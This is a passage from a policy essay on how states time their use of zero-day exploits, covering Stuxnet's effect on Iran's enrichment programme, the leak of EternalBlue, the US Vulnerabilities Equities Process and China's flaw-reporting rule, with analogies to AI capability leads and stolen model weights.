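Neither set of counts rules out a wave of secret use. Both include months before the April announcement, and neither separates old stockpiled exploits from new ones. State use was also already rising. Cybersecurity Dive reports that Google's researchers linked at least 10 zero-days to Chinese espionage groups in 2025, twice the 2024 figure. The most important reason is the delay in detection. If it takes eight months, the median Bilge and Dumitras found, many of the exploits agencies began using in May 2026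 could stay hidden until 2027.

Instead of attacking, an agency in a hurry could quietly use an expiring exploit to install implants on many networks and decide later what to do with them. So far there is no good evidence that holders used up their stockpiles in 2026, and the visible increase is small enough to have other causes.

### Stealth and persistence of an AI lead

For an AI lead, *P* is the chance that the leader will still be the only one with an ability next month if it doesn't use it, and *S* is the chance if it does. *P* can be low. Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions* describes a narrow gap between closed and open-weight models by summer 2026, when a researcher used the open-weight model Kimi K3 to find new vulnerabilities.

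The larger difference from exploits is in *S*. A company that runs its best model on its own research doesn't have to show anyone what the model can do. Rivals then catch up no faster than if the model had gone unused, so *S* is about equal to *P*. The loss from using the ability, *w*(*P* − *S*)*V*, is therefore close to zero, and the leader should use it for anything worth doing.

A short lead is worth much more if using it doesn't tend to end it. Suppose a lead has a five-in-six chance of surviving each month, so that it lasts six months on average, and the roll of an ordinary die sets the stakes each month. If using the lead reveals nothing, the leader can act every month and gain 3.5 × 6 = 21, ignoring discounting. If each use had a 90% chance of ending the lead, the best policy would be to wait for a roll of 4 or higher, and the lead would be worth only 4.7. States that keep exploits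 for years are a poor guide to how an AI leader should behave, because their main reason to wait is that use may destroy the exploit.

Some uses of an AI lead do shorten it. If the leader sells access to its model, rivals can catch up through distillation. Open coercion may persuade other countries to pay for an alternative, as China's export ban did. For such uses *S* is below *P*, and the leader again has a reason to save them for high stakes.

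### Retaliation, rivals and use that builds capability

Axelrod and Iliev acknowledge that their model has only one side making decisions. It includes neither deterrence nor other holders of exploits. Retaliation is easy to add by subtracting a fixed amount from the attacker's payoff for each use. If that amount is 2, the best threshold on the ordinary die rises from 4 to 5 at *P* = 0.95, and from 2 to 3 at *P* = 0.5.

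Rivals can lower the threshold much further. Suppose two states hold the same exploit, each rolls its own die, and use by either has a 90% chance of exposing the flaw for both. If both wait for a 4 or higher, each acts in half of all years, which cuts the other's *P* from 0.95 to about 0.53. Each would then do best to act on a 2 or higher. But if both do that, *P* falls to about 0.24, and each does better to act at once, whatever the roll. Both end up with about 3.5 instead of the 4.7 that either could have had alone. A state rarely knows what its rivals hold, so merely suspecting that one has the same exploit may be enough to make it act early.

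The model also treats each gain as separate from the exploit that produced it. But some uses build further capability, as when a developer's best model helps design the next one. The benefit of acting early is then larger than this month's stakes, and the equation understates the loss from waiting.

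## Stuxnet and Iran's enrichment programme

Stuxnet, the malware that damaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, is an unusually good test of what a state can gain from zero-days, because inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear watchdog, counted the plant's centrifuges every few months before, during and after the attack. Even so, estimates of how far the attack set Iran back range from nothing to five years or more.

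### The operation, 2007 to 2010

A centrifuge spins uranium gas to raise its share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Engineers link centrifuges into cascades, which at Natanz had 164 machines each. The same kind of centrifuge can produce both the low-enriched uranium that most power stations use, with a few per cent of uranium-235, and the uranium that weapons need, with about 90%.

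The United States and Israel reportedly created Stuxnet, according to the Washington Institute, an American think tank. Ralph Langner, a German security specialist who analysed the code, concluded at the end of 2010 that the attackers wanted to delay enrichment through slow, incremental damage rather than wreck the plant all at once. This could work only as long as the Iranian engineers blamed the damage on something else. *More on Stuxnet* (Schneier, 2013) cites Langner's later estimate that more than half of the development cost went on hiding the attack. The attackers also needed a mock-up centrifuge cascade to test on and detailed knowledge of the plant. If Natanz was the target, they knew which controllers and motor drives it used. *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (Albright, Brannan and Walrond, 2010) points out that even the IAEA did not know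 this.

The first known version of Stuxnet was apparently active by late 2007. It closed valves in six of the 18 cascades in a module, one of the plant's large units, and hid this from the operators by taking over the monitoring system. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5 rev. 1* (2013) suggests that this could have broken many centrifuges without making the operators suspicious. This version spread through project files that engineers shared, without using zero-days. Symantec did not establish how it attacked the plant until early 2013.

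The attackers released a more aggressive version of Stuxnet in June 2009, according to World Politics Review's *Stuxnet and Cyberpower in War*. It changed the centrifuges' speed in short bursts about a month apart. The plant's control system had no internet connection, so the malware probably had to arrive on a removable drive that an employee had used in an infected computer. The attackers made it spread widely to improve the chances of this happening. The 2010 versions used four zero-days and infected more than 100,000 computers in Iran and elsewhere. One of the four was the Windows shortcut flaw that Bilge and Dumitras traced back to 30 months before its disclosure.

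VirusBlokAda, a small Belarusian security firm, identified the malware on 17 June 2010 (Shakarian, *Stuxnet*, 2011). Microsoft repaired the four flaws over the following months, and antivirus companies updated their products to detect the code. The attackers had set the malware to stop on 24 June 2012, so when it was discovered they lost its disguise and at most two more years of using this version.

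The operation went undetected for at least two and a half years. False readings and limited damage kept it secret, in a plant where centrifuges often broke anyway. Zero-days did little to hide it, and the version that spread without them went undetected longest. In the terms of the timing model, by using zero-days the attackers gave up stealth for a better chance of reaching the target.

### What the inspectors counted

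Natanz had 8,692 installed centrifuges in November 2009, a record for the plant. Between then and late January 2010, module A26, the second of the plant's three, had serious problems. Albright and colleagues compiled the IAEA's figures for the module's 18 cascades.

| Date | Enriching uranium | Under vacuum, with no uranium fed in | Disconnected or not under vacuum |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2009 | 12 | 6 | 0 |
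| 12 August 2009 | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| 2 November 2009 | 6 | 12 | 0 |
| 31 January 2010 | 6 | 1 | 11 |
| 24 May 2010 | 6 | 7 | 5 |
| 28 August 2010 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

The 11 disconnected cascades contained 1,804 centrifuges. Iran replaced about 1,000 of them, or 11% of all the centrifuges installed. Officials close to the IAEA estimated that up to 10% normally break each year, so the plant lost roughly as many in a few months as it might otherwise have lost in a year. Langner expected the next inspection to reveal many more broken machines, but the institute's estimate in February 2011 was still about 1,000.

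Iran recovered quickly from Stuxnet, despite sanctions that barred it from buying nuclear equipment abroad. Warrick (2011) reports in *Iran's Natanz nuclear facility recovered quickly from Stuxnet cyberattack* that the IAEA's cameras filmed workers carrying out crates of broken equipment, and then hundreds of new machines arriving.

Production of low-enriched uranium rose significantly between November 2009 and February 2010, while the machines were failing, and then held steady for many months. However, the plant was using more uranium gas per kilogram of product, and output stayed far below the centrifuges' design capacity. In November 2010, Iran stopped all enrichment at Natanz for up to a week (Albright, Stricker and Walrond, *IAEA Iran Safeguards Report*, 2010). Iran gave no reason, but it may have been repairing damage or removing the malware.

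Stuxnet probably caused the failures in A26, but nobody has proved it in public. The normal and maximum speeds written into the code closely match those of Iran's centrifuges. President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad admitted that hostile software had caused problems in a limited number of machines, although the head of Iran's atomic agency had said a few days earlier that his staff had prevented any harm. Albright and colleagues could not confirm that the plant used the motor drives that the code checked for. They also considered a bad batch of centrifuges as a possible cause, but that would not explain why the machines took so long to fail.

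### How long the delay was

The security company Kaspersky Lab gave the longest estimate: it thought the attack might have set Iran back by five years or more. Officials and some analysts put the delay at one to two years. Barzashka (2013) argued in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?* that there had been no significant setback.

A five-year setback from Stuxnet is hard to believe. In January 2011 the United States estimated that Iran could produce enough weapon-grade uranium for a bomb in about a year, according to PBS (2011). By February Iran had enough low-enriched uranium for one or two bombs if it enriched the material much further.

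Much of the remaining disagreement is about what to measure. In August 2009, Iran was feeding uranium into 28 cascades across the plant. The number had fallen to 23 by January 2010 and was still 23 that August. The IAEA's November report recorded about 1,000 more centrifuges in use, or six cascades, which brought the total back to about 29. By this measure, Iran took about 15 months to return to its earlier level. This is only a rough guide to the delay, because the first part of the fall may have had another cause, and without the attack Iran might have grown well beyond 28 cascades. But it makes one to two years a reasonable estimate of the delay to the plant's expansion.

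Dawn's *Stuxnet rattled Iran but atom work goes on* (2011) reports on the institute's February 2011 update. The institute thought that Stuxnet had slowed the plant's expansion and used up part of a limited supply of centrifuges, but had not delayed the growth of the uranium stock.

Barzashka relies on the same IAEA data, which show that the plant's performance improved every year, including the period in which Stuxnet was supposedly destroying it. She concedes that growth might have been faster without the attack. This concession is important because slower growth is a delay, even if output still rises. The falling number of working cascades and the wasted gas both suggest that the plant produced less than it could have. Her evidence is good against the claim that Stuxnet crippled the programme, but it doesn't rule out a delay of several months.

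She also argues that the attack was of net benefit to Iran if its government wanted a bomb. Infosecurity Magazine's *Did Stuxnet help rather than hinder Iran's nuclear program?* summarises her argument that Iran became more careful about protecting its facilities, while the rest of the world thought the programme had suffered a major setback and left it to progress quietly. It is plausible that Iran became more careful, but Natanz was still vulnerable. In April 2021 sabotage cut the plant's power, including its backup supply, which apparently gave the attackers another way to damage centrifuges. Zetter's *Sabotage at Iranian Nuclear Plant Was Likely Meant to Permanently Damage Centrifuges* reports Albright's view that the abrupt stop probably destroyed some of them.

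Even if Stuxnet delayed enrichment, it need not have delayed a bomb by the same amount. A plant with 10% fewer working centrifuges needs about 11% longer to make the same quantity of uranium, which adds only about six weeks to an estimate of one year. The risk of detection also held Iran back more than a lack of centrifuges did, and Stuxnet did not increase that risk. PBS describes a wide consensus in early 2011 that Iran was unlikely to rush for a weapon in the next two years, because inspectors would probably notice missing uranium within two months, long before Iran could finish.

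### Cost and organisation

In 2013, the political scientist Jon Lindsay argued that Stuxnet was evidence against the idea that cyberattacks let the weak threaten the strong. He argued that such weapons were so complex to build that they favoured states that were already powerful, and that even those states gained only a little. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, quotes his view that Stuxnet at best produced "only a temporary slow-down in the enrichment rate itself".

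In *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?* (2017), Rebecca Slayton compared Stuxnet's costs and benefits for both sides. She found that it probably cost the attackers more than it cost Iran and was relatively ineffective. She explains this by arguing that attackers generally have less of an advantage when they target machinery rather than information, and that much depends on how well each side is organised.

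Brandon Valeriano, reviewing Slayton's article for the scholarly forum ISSF, suggested that what Stuxnet achieved was a more important question than what it cost. This seems right for a country as rich as the United States. The cost would have been trivial if the operation had stopped an Iranian bomb or prevented a war, and even a low cost would not have been justified if it achieved nothing. Cost still affects which states can attempt such an operation and how often they can repeat it.

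### Iran's programme after the window closed

Iran's stock of low-enriched uranium grew from 839 kg in 2008 to 8,271 kg in 2013, according to the Cato Institute. The stock kept growing until November 2013, when Iran accepted an interim agreement that froze parts of the programme. In 2015 it agreed with the United States and five other powers to limit its centrifuges and uranium stock in return for relief from sanctions. The United States left in 2018, and Iran later went well past the agreement's limits.

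By June 2025, Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60%, according to an IAEA estimate cited in *The status of Iran's uranium enrichment programme* (Murphy, 2026). That was enough for ten weapons if enriched further. On 13 June Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites, and the United States soon joined in. In 12 days they destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be operating, whereas Stuxnet had removed about a ninth of the centrifuges at one of them.

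Yet the bombing also left much of the problem in place. Experts interviewed by Scientific American said Iran appeared to have moved its enriched uranium beforehand. The two countries struck nuclear sites again in a new war that began on 28 February 2026. In November, RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country* (2026) described a standoff in which large-scale fighting had mostly stopped but nobody had settled what would happen to the uranium.

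Because of the bombing, the outside world also lost its view of the programme. After Stuxnet, inspectors kept counting centrifuges, because Iran had no open act of war to respond to. Since June 2025, Iran has not let them return to the bombed sites. It had declared another enrichment plant at Isfahan the day before the bombing started, and Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that the IAEA still does not know exactly where that plant is or whether it contains nuclear material. A small delay under inspection may be worth more than it appears when the alternative is a large delay that nobody can measure.

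### Whether a delay can be a lasting gain

Suppose Stuxnet had stopped Iran's uranium stock from growing for a year, which is more than the production figures support. At the average growth rate between 2008 and 2013, the stock would have been about 1,500 kg smaller at every later date, unless Iran caught up. The gap would have outlasted the exploits, but it would have mattered less and less once Iran had enough material for several weapons. A delay is therefore a lasting gain mainly when it allows something to happen that improves the attacker's later position.

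The 2015 nuclear agreement is the obvious candidate for a benefit that outlasted Stuxnet's exploits. The Christian Science Monitor's *The troubling Stuxnet effect* argues that the attack helped delay enrichment long enough for diplomats to reach a deal, although it rejects the idea that Stuxnet pushed the two sides into talks. If that is correct, the attack contributed to limits on Iran that took effect five years after the exploits had stopped working. The benefit would have lasted only a few years, but it ended because the United States chose to leave the agreement.

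The timing makes it hard to credit Stuxnet's delay for the interim agreement. The talks closest to the delay, in Geneva in December 2010 and Istanbul in January 2011, failed, and Iran expanded its enrichment programme for almost three more years before it accepted the agreement. If Stuxnet caused a full year's delay, which is a generous assumption, Iran's stock in 2013 would have been about 9,800 kg without it, instead of 8,271 kg. It is unclear why diplomats could make a deal at the lower figure but not at the higher one. Sanctions and the election of a new Iranian president in 2013 better explain when the agreement was reached.

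Stuxnet may have influenced Israel's decisions more than Iran's. The institute regarded attacks like Stuxnet as an alternative to air strikes, which most observers expected to be ineffective or to backfire. In January 2011, the outgoing head of the Israeli intelligence agency Mossad said Iran might not have a nuclear weapon before 2015, and the risk of war appeared to recede. The new head of Israel's military intelligence soon contradicted him, saying Iran could build a bomb within two years. Still, the belief that Iran had fallen behind could have made an early strike seem less urgent, even if the delay was small.

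That is the same belief Barzashka counts as a benefit to Iran, and both effects could be real. Israel held back, and Iran went on enriching. Postponing a war can save many lives, but it leaves the attacker stronger only if the attacker uses the time better than the target does. Iran used the time between 2010 and 2013 to build up its stock, and in 2025 Israel and the United States bombed a programme much closer to a weapon than the one Stuxnet had attacked. On the public evidence, Stuxnet produced a temporary delay and no lasting strategic gain. Proof that it prevented an Israeli strike before 2013, and that the agreement depended on this, would make a good case for the opposite verdict.

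## EternalBlue, from NSA tool to WannaCry and NotPetya

The NSA lost exclusive control of EternalBlue, an exploit for Microsoft Windows, because somebody obtained a copy and published it, whereas Stuxnet's exploits expired after a security firm found the malware. The agency had reportedly used EternalBlue to collect intelligence for more than five years. Within eleven weeks of its publication, other attackers had built it into WannaCry and NotPetya, two of the most destructive cyberattacks on record.

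### How the NSA lost its exploit

EternalBlue used a flaw in the way Windows shares files over a network. An attacker with access to one computer could take over others on the same network without any user opening a file or clicking a link. According to emptywheel's *The EternalBlue Source Might Have Been Able to "Fish DOD with Dynamite"*, one former NSA employee told The Washington Post that the intelligence haul was "unreal", and another compared it to "fishing with dynamite".

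People at the agency understood the danger. IBTimes UK's *Did the NSA know it was hacked?* reports that a former official feared a target would discover the exploit and turn it against the United States, which would leave the entire Department of Defense vulnerable. Some staff wanted to tell Microsoft, according to SC Magazine's *Global outcry following NSA's handling of hacking tool which led to WannaCry*, but the NSA kept the flaw secret.

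In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing NSA tools and offered the rest to the highest bidder. Nobody has publicly established who they were. Schneier (2019), in *Leaked NSA Hacking Tools*, says most people believe the group was a front for the Russian government. Task & Purpose, an American military news site, repeats reports, still unproven, that the tools came from Harold Martin, a former contractor who pleaded guilty in March 2019 after taking classified material home for more than 20 years.

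The NSA eventually warned Microsoft in private, and Microsoft released a patch a month before the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue. CERT-EU (2019), the security team for the European Union's institutions, dates the publication to 14 April 2017.

| Date | Event | Days from the patch |
|---|---|---|
| By early 2012 | The NSA is using EternalBlue | More than 1,800 before |
| 31 March 2016 | A Chinese group uses related NSA tools | 348 before |
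| August 2016 | The Shadow Brokers publish their first samples | About 200 before |
| 14 March 2017 | Microsoft releases the patch; **the patch gap opens** | 0 |
| 14 April 2017 | The Shadow Brokers publish EternalBlue | 31 after |
| 12 May 2017 | WannaCry | 59 after |
| 27 June 2017 | NotPetya | 105 after |

Packet Storm's *Fearing Shadow Brokers Leak NSA Reported Critical Flaw To Microsoft* says that the Post gave no date for the NSA's warning and that Microsoft would not confirm the NSA was its source. If the NSA gave the warning in August 2016, Microsoft needed seven months to produce a patch. If the NSA waited until early 2017, it left Windows users exposed for months after it had reason to think that strangers had its tools.

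### Damage during the patch gap

WannaCry encrypted a computer's files, demanded a ransom and used EternalBlue to spread to other machines. It infected more than 300,000 computers, all of which could have been patched beforehand except those running versions of Windows that Microsoft no longer supported. The attack came two days short of two months after the patch was released, so a company that allowed itself two months to install updates could still have been infected.

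NotPetya damaged some computers that had the patch. It entered Ukrainian companies through an update to accounting software, then used EternalBlue to spread to unpatched machines. It collected passwords from those machines and used them to get into patched ones, so a single unpatched computer could endanger an otherwise well-maintained network. NotPetya looked like ransomware, but victims had no practical way to recover their data.

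WannaCry and NotPetya each caused billions of dollars in damage, according to Axios' *China-linked group used NSA hacking tools before they leaked* (2019). For WannaCry, even $2 billion would average more than $6,000 for each of 300,000 computers. That is several times the price of an office PC, so most of the loss probably came from interrupted work.

The Shadow Brokers' leak saved the attackers behind WannaCry and NotPetya the work of finding the flaw and building an exploit. The patch alone would have helped them less, because they would still have had to turn it into a working exploit.

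Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, blamed the government for hoarding flaws. Fortune (2017) quotes him comparing the leak to the theft of Tomahawk missiles from the American military. Thomas Rid objected to this kind of comparison, and it does miss an important difference. Unlike a military whose missile is stolen, the NSA still had EternalBlue after the theft. The patch reduced the exploit's value, and the NSA had to give up its own access to protect everyone else.

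### Who gained and who lost

The NSA gained intelligence from EternalBlue, but almost all of it remains secret. The public descriptions come from unnamed former employees, who had some reason to speak well of their old agency's work, although they also told the Post about the risks. They described how much the NSA collected, but a large amount of intelligence may include little that anyone acts on. No public source connects EternalBlue to a foiled attack, a better treaty or any other result.

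Other states obtained some of the same tools without developing them. The earliest known case came before the leak. *Buckeye*, by the security company Symantec, describes how a Chinese espionage group of that name, also known as APT3, carried out an attack in Hong Kong on 31 March 2016 and another on an educational institution in Belgium an hour later. In both attacks the group installed a version of DoublePulsar, an NSA program that keeps a way into a computer open for later use. To deliver it, the group used one flaw that the NSA also had an exploit for and a second zero-day of its own. By September 2016 the group had a better version of its delivery tool that worked on newer computers. Someone was still using the tool two years later.

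Symantec does not know how Buckeye got DoublePulsar. Its leading theory is that the group recorded an NSA attack as it crossed a network and rebuilt the tool from the recording. Buckeye never used the NSA's software for managing its tools, which suggests that Buckeye had only a few of those tools. Check Point Research's *The Story of Jian* found strong evidence that a second Chinese group, APT31, had the actual files of another exploit by the Equation Group, the security industry's name for the hackers behind the NSA tools.

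The NSA's exclusive use of these tools therefore ended earlier than the leak suggests, and the public learned about Buckeye only in 2019. If Symantec's theory is right, Buckeye was able to copy the tools because the NSA had used them, although they kept working for the NSA. The timing model doesn't account for this risk of using an exploit.

The attackers behind WannaCry and NotPetya gained much less than their victims lost. The United States blamed North Korea for WannaCry and Russia for NotPetya. NotPetya briefly disrupted Ukraine's economy, but it also hit companies around the world, including in Russia, and there is no sign that it improved Russia's position in the war with Ukraine.

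The net result is hard to judge. The benefits went to one government and are secret, while the losses fell mostly on companies and public services in other countries and are fairly well known. A public account will therefore look worse than a full one, and nobody outside the government can say by how much.

It is also unclear how much of the damage the NSA's secrecy caused. If the agency had told Microsoft about the flaw in 2012, nearly all Windows computers would have had the patch by 2017. But the Shadow Brokers published other exploits too, and the attackers might have used one of those. NotPetya also spread by stealing passwords, which would have worked even on patched computers.

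Even a full account might not settle whether the NSA made a lasting strategic gain. Such a gain is measured only in relative power, so a British hospital's losses barely affect it. Five years of excellent intelligence could count as a strategic gain even if the world was worse off overall.

### The Vulnerabilities Equities Process

The US government uses the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP), which it created in 2010, to decide whether to keep a newly found flaw secret or disclose it. Zetter describes the process in *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report*. An agency that finds a zero-day submits a description and recommends whether to disclose the flaw. Within one business day, the VEP's secretariat notifies the other members, which include the CIA, the NSA and the departments of Justice, Homeland Security, State and Energy. They have five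 days to say how either choice would affect their offensive or defensive operations, and they vote if they cannot agree.

If the board decides to disclose a flaw, the agency has seven business days to do so. If the board decides to keep it secret, it reviews the flaw again every year, or within a day of learning that criminals or a foreign state are exploiting it.

The charter, revised in 2017, makes disclosure the default unless the government has a "demonstrable, overriding interest" in using the flaw for intelligence, law enforcement or national security. The board also considers the risk to critical infrastructure and the public. Katie Moussouris, a former Microsoft security strategist, told Zetter there is no reliable formula for assessing this risk. Even Microsoft struggles to find out how many medical devices and bank machines contain a given piece of its code.

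Under the rules, the board does not review flaws that an agency buys under a non-disclosure agreement or gets from a foreign partner under a similar arrangement. The agency only has to report that it has them.

EternalBlue may have escaped proper review simply because the NSA was the only agency reviewing flaws when it found this one. Schneier, in *Why the NSA Makes Us More Vulnerable to Cyberattacks*, infers from the Post's "more than five years" that the NSA found the flaw after the process began in 2010. But Michael Daniel, who was President Obama's cybersecurity adviser, told Zetter that between 2010 and 2013 only the NSA reviewed flaws, and did so internally. If both are right, the agency that benefited most from EternalBlue was also the only one that weighed the risk to everyone else when it first decided to keep it.

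The government has long claimed that it discloses more than 90% of the flaws it reviews. The first official count appeared in early 2025, in the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's one-page *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix*. In the 2023 fiscal year, the government disclosed 39 vulnerabilities, of which 29 were new submissions and ten were flaws it had earlier decided to keep secret. Nobody recorded how many of the 39 flaws vendors then patched.

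These figures can't confirm the 90% claim without the number of flaws kept, and they fit it rather awkwardly. If the 29 new disclosures were at least 90% of new submissions, the board kept no more than about three new flaws that year, while releasing ten old ones. A stock that gains three flaws a year can't lose ten a year for long, and rediscovery and software updates would shrink it further. Either 2023 was unusual, the board had kept many more flaws in the past, or the true share of disclosures was below 90%. Any flaws exempt from review would be in addition to those the board kept.

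A president can change most of the process because it is policy rather than law, but the administration must inform Congress's intelligence committees. When the figures came out, the new Trump administration had promised more offensive hacking. Jason Healey, a former government cybersecurity strategist, told Zetter he could easily imagine secrecy becoming the default.

The main public change since then has been a separate body for flaws found with AI. In June 2026 President Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order that required the Treasury, in consultation with the NSA and others, to form a clearinghouse to check such flaws and coordinate patches. The order contains no reference to the VEP and no rule on whether the NSA may exploit a reported flaw before the vendor fixes it.

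The clearinghouse, Gold Eagle, opened in July. According to *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), an alert by the law firm Wiley Rein, it passes flaws on through an existing government disclosure platform and does not replace older reporting programmes. It deals mainly with flaws that companies volunteer for repair, unlike the VEP, which handles flaws the government might prefer to exploit. In September, Healey and Daniel argued in *After the Flood* (2026) that AI was about to uncover so many flaws that the VEP itself had to change. The choice between secrecy and repair came up again later that year over weaknesses AI found in cryptography.

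### Low collision rates and the risk of theft

The best argument for keeping flaws secret is that other people seldom find the same ones. An agency that discloses a flaw loses its exploit, and the disclosure protects the public only if someone else would have found and used the flaw. RAND put the rate at which others find the same flaw at 5.7% a year, so most disclosures would add little safety in the first year. The United States would lose a source of intelligence, while its rivals could still use the different flaws they had found.

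EternalBlue does little to contradict this if one considers only independent rediscovery. The flaw stayed out of public view for at least five years, about as long as the RAND figures suggest. The secret was lost because somebody took the exploit, which can happen however hard the flaw is to find.

Suppose an agency has 100 exploits and there is a 5% chance each year that a hostile thief copies all of them. The 5% is invented, since nobody outside an agency can estimate the risk. On average, the agency loses five exploits a year to theft, about as many as it loses to collisions. But it loses a few to collisions every year, while it loses none to theft in most years and all 100 in one year out of twenty. The thief then has 100 unpatched flaws to use at once, and a vendor who gets many warnings together may take longer to fix each flaw.

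Reviewers who consider one flaw at a time can easily overlook that adding an exploit to the collection hardly changes the chance of a break-in but increases what the thief gets. An agency can limit the loss by keeping fewer exploits, storing them separately and preparing to warn vendors as soon as it suspects a theft.

Low collision rates support keeping a flaw secret, but they also make the theft of an exploit more harmful. A stolen exploit saves thieves only a little time if they would probably have found the flaw soon anyway, but it can give them a capability they might otherwise have lacked for years.

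When an agency discloses a flaw voluntarily, users can install the patch while few or no hostile attackers have an exploit, but after a theft, the thief can already attack when the patch gap opens. The Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue a month after Microsoft released its patch. If they had published it before the patch, every Windows computer with file sharing exposed would have been open to attack, including fully updated ones.

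AI weakens the case for secrecy by making duplicate discoveries more common. Jeremy Stanley, who handles security reports for open-source software, wrote in April 2026 that he was tempted to assume others could trivially find any flaw found with a language model, and to stop keeping such reports secret (*Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, oss-security mailing list, 2026). Another contributor pointed to similar views among developers of the Linux kernel and of the software that looks up internet addresses. This was partly a reaction to the number of reports. In *AI Could Shrink the Supply of Exploits Governments Rely On*, Ofonagoro (2026) suggests that governments could also lose some of their exploits as discovery gets faster.

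The risk of theft has spread beyond intelligence agencies. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2026) reports that Anthropic and its partners in Project Glasswing found more than 10,000 serious flaws within a month, and that organisations were finding them faster than they could patch them. Until the flaws are patched, a list of them is useful to an attacker in much the same way as a stockpile of exploits, even though its owners only want to repair the software. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) reports that when Gold Eagle opened, the administration had not said how it would protect the initiative's sensitive data.

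### Stolen exploits and stolen AI models

Theft can end an AI lead in a similar way. A model's abilities are stored in its weights, the numbers that training produces. A rival who copies the leading model's weights immediately has an equally capable model, without repeating the research or the training run. Distillation is slower because the rival still has to train its own model. The victim may also not notice the theft for a long time, as the three-year delay in exposing Buckeye suggests.

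A stolen exploit is much easier to use than a stolen frontier model, however. EternalBlue was a small program that ran on an ordinary computer, and WannaCry used it to spread from the victims' own machines. A frontier model needs a large amount of specialised hardware, which limits how many copies a thief can run. A few copies may be enough to search one target's software for flaws, but matching the leader's research would take many more, so a criminal gang would gain far less from the theft than a state with its own data centres.

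The thief also gets only one version of the model, while the leader keeps improving its own. If the leader is six months ahead, the thief would have reached the stolen model's level on its own in six months. The theft therefore saves it at most six months, unless it uses the model to speed up its research or does something lasting with it before then. Stealing an exploit can save much more time, because the thief might have needed years to find the same flaw or might never have found it.

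A skilled thief who has only one version of a tool can still improve it. Buckeye added its own zero-day to what it had taken from the NSA. Similarly, a rival could retrain a stolen model for its own purposes.

The NSA could respond to the theft of EternalBlue by warning Microsoft, which could patch the flaw, but no patch can disable a stolen AI model. The leader can still help defenders fix the flaws that the model is likely to find, and Aspen Digital recommends giving operators of critical infrastructure AI tools for this work now. That would protect operators from some cyberattacks that use the model, but the thief could still use it in other ways.

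## Replacing exploits as they expire in espionage and spyware

An intelligence agency that loses an exploit, as the NSA lost EternalBlue, can continue spying if it has others. With a steady supply of new exploits, it can keep spying for decades, even though no single exploit lasts that long.

### How large the supply has to be

In *Sleight of hand*, Cary and Del Rosso (2023) compare software flaws to raspberries because both go bad fast. They argue that even a large collection soon becomes useless unless its owner keeps adding to it. The secret flaws in Ablon and Bogart's data lasted almost seven years on average, so "soon" is too strong for them, but even those need replacing eventually.

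If an agency finds *λ* new exploits a year for a product its targets use, at random times, and each works for *L* years on average, then it has an average of *λL* working exploits and has none for a fraction exp(−*λL*) of the time. With one new exploit every two years and a mean life of 6.9 years, the agency has about 3.5 working exploits on average and has none only 3% of the time. If others find a third of the surviving flaws every 90 days, the illustrative rate from earlier, the mean life falls to about seven months and the agency has no working exploit 74% of the time. To get back to 3%, it would need 5.7 new exploits a year, 11 times as many. Continuous access is still possible when exploits expire faster, but it is more expensive. An AI developer can similarly renew its lead by finishing a stronger model before rivals match its last one.

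The agency can manage with fewer exploits than this, because it needs one only to get in. Mandiant's investigators found that BRICKSTORM, an implant for network devices, had stayed in place for nearly 400 days in some cases. Kutscher reports a median stay of 122 days for espionage, compared with 14 days for all intrusions. Many organisations keep their logs for only 90 days, so when they discover a 400-day intrusion, the record of how it began has been gone for about 310 days. If investigators can't tell which flaw let the attacker in, the vendor doesn't know what to patch, and the exploit may keep working against other targets.

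Spies can also target devices that are unlikely to be checked. Routers and the gateways that connect remote staff to an office network usually can't run the security software that protects ordinary computers, and they have little storage for evidence of an intrusion. BRICKSTORM routinely survives restarts and standard clean-up on such devices. An intruder there can read passwords as they pass through, without going deeper into the network. Just over half of the zero-days that Charrier and colleagues linked to state espionage groups in 2025 were in security products and devices at the edge of a network. One group used two zero-days in the same remote-access product within three months, according to Help Net Security, so it evidently had a replacement ready or could get one quickly.

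### China's 48-hour rule

Since September 2021, China has required companies doing business there to report flaws in their products to its industry ministry within 48 hours of discovery. Researchers may not publish a flaw before a patch exists unless they coordinate with the product's owner and the ministry, and they may not publish code that demonstrates it. American law has no such reporting duty, and researchers in the United States report flaws voluntarily, for money or prestige.

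Cary and Del Rosso traced where the reports go. The industry ministry must share them with the police ministry and with China's national computer emergency team. The emergency team runs a database that its partners can read. These partners include a known military contractor and a Beijing office of the Ministry of State Security (MSS), China's main civilian intelligence service.

The MSS also has its own database, to which 151 security companies contribute. These companies employ at least 1,190 researchers, who supply at least 1,955 flaws a year, at least 141 of them critical. By comparison, BUSBY's collection grew by about 15 exploits a year. Many critical flaws never become usable exploits, but if one in ten of those 141 did, the MSS would get about as many exploits a year from its database as BUSBY added.

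Flaws that arrive under the 48-hour rule are less useful to spies because the vendor usually knows about them too. If the vendor needs 90 days to write a patch, the government has a head start of about 88 days, followed by a patch gap in which it competes with every other attacker. That is far shorter than the life of a typical BUSBY exploit. The rule is therefore better for providing a steady flow of short-lived exploits than for building a stockpile.

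How much of this flow ends up in attacks is uncertain. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *China's Cyber Capabilities* (2022) states that the MSS exploits flaws submitted to the government. Microsoft saw Chinese groups use more zero-days in the rule's first year and thought the rule was the likely reason. The Strategist's *How China is using network vulnerabilities to boost its cyber capabilities* (2022) took this as a sign that fears of stockpiling had probably come true, but Cary and Del Rosso cautioned that less than a year of data does not make a trend. Google's later counts for Chinese espionage groups did not rise steadily either, falling in 2024 before rising again in 2025.

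### Exchange in 2021 and SharePoint in 2025

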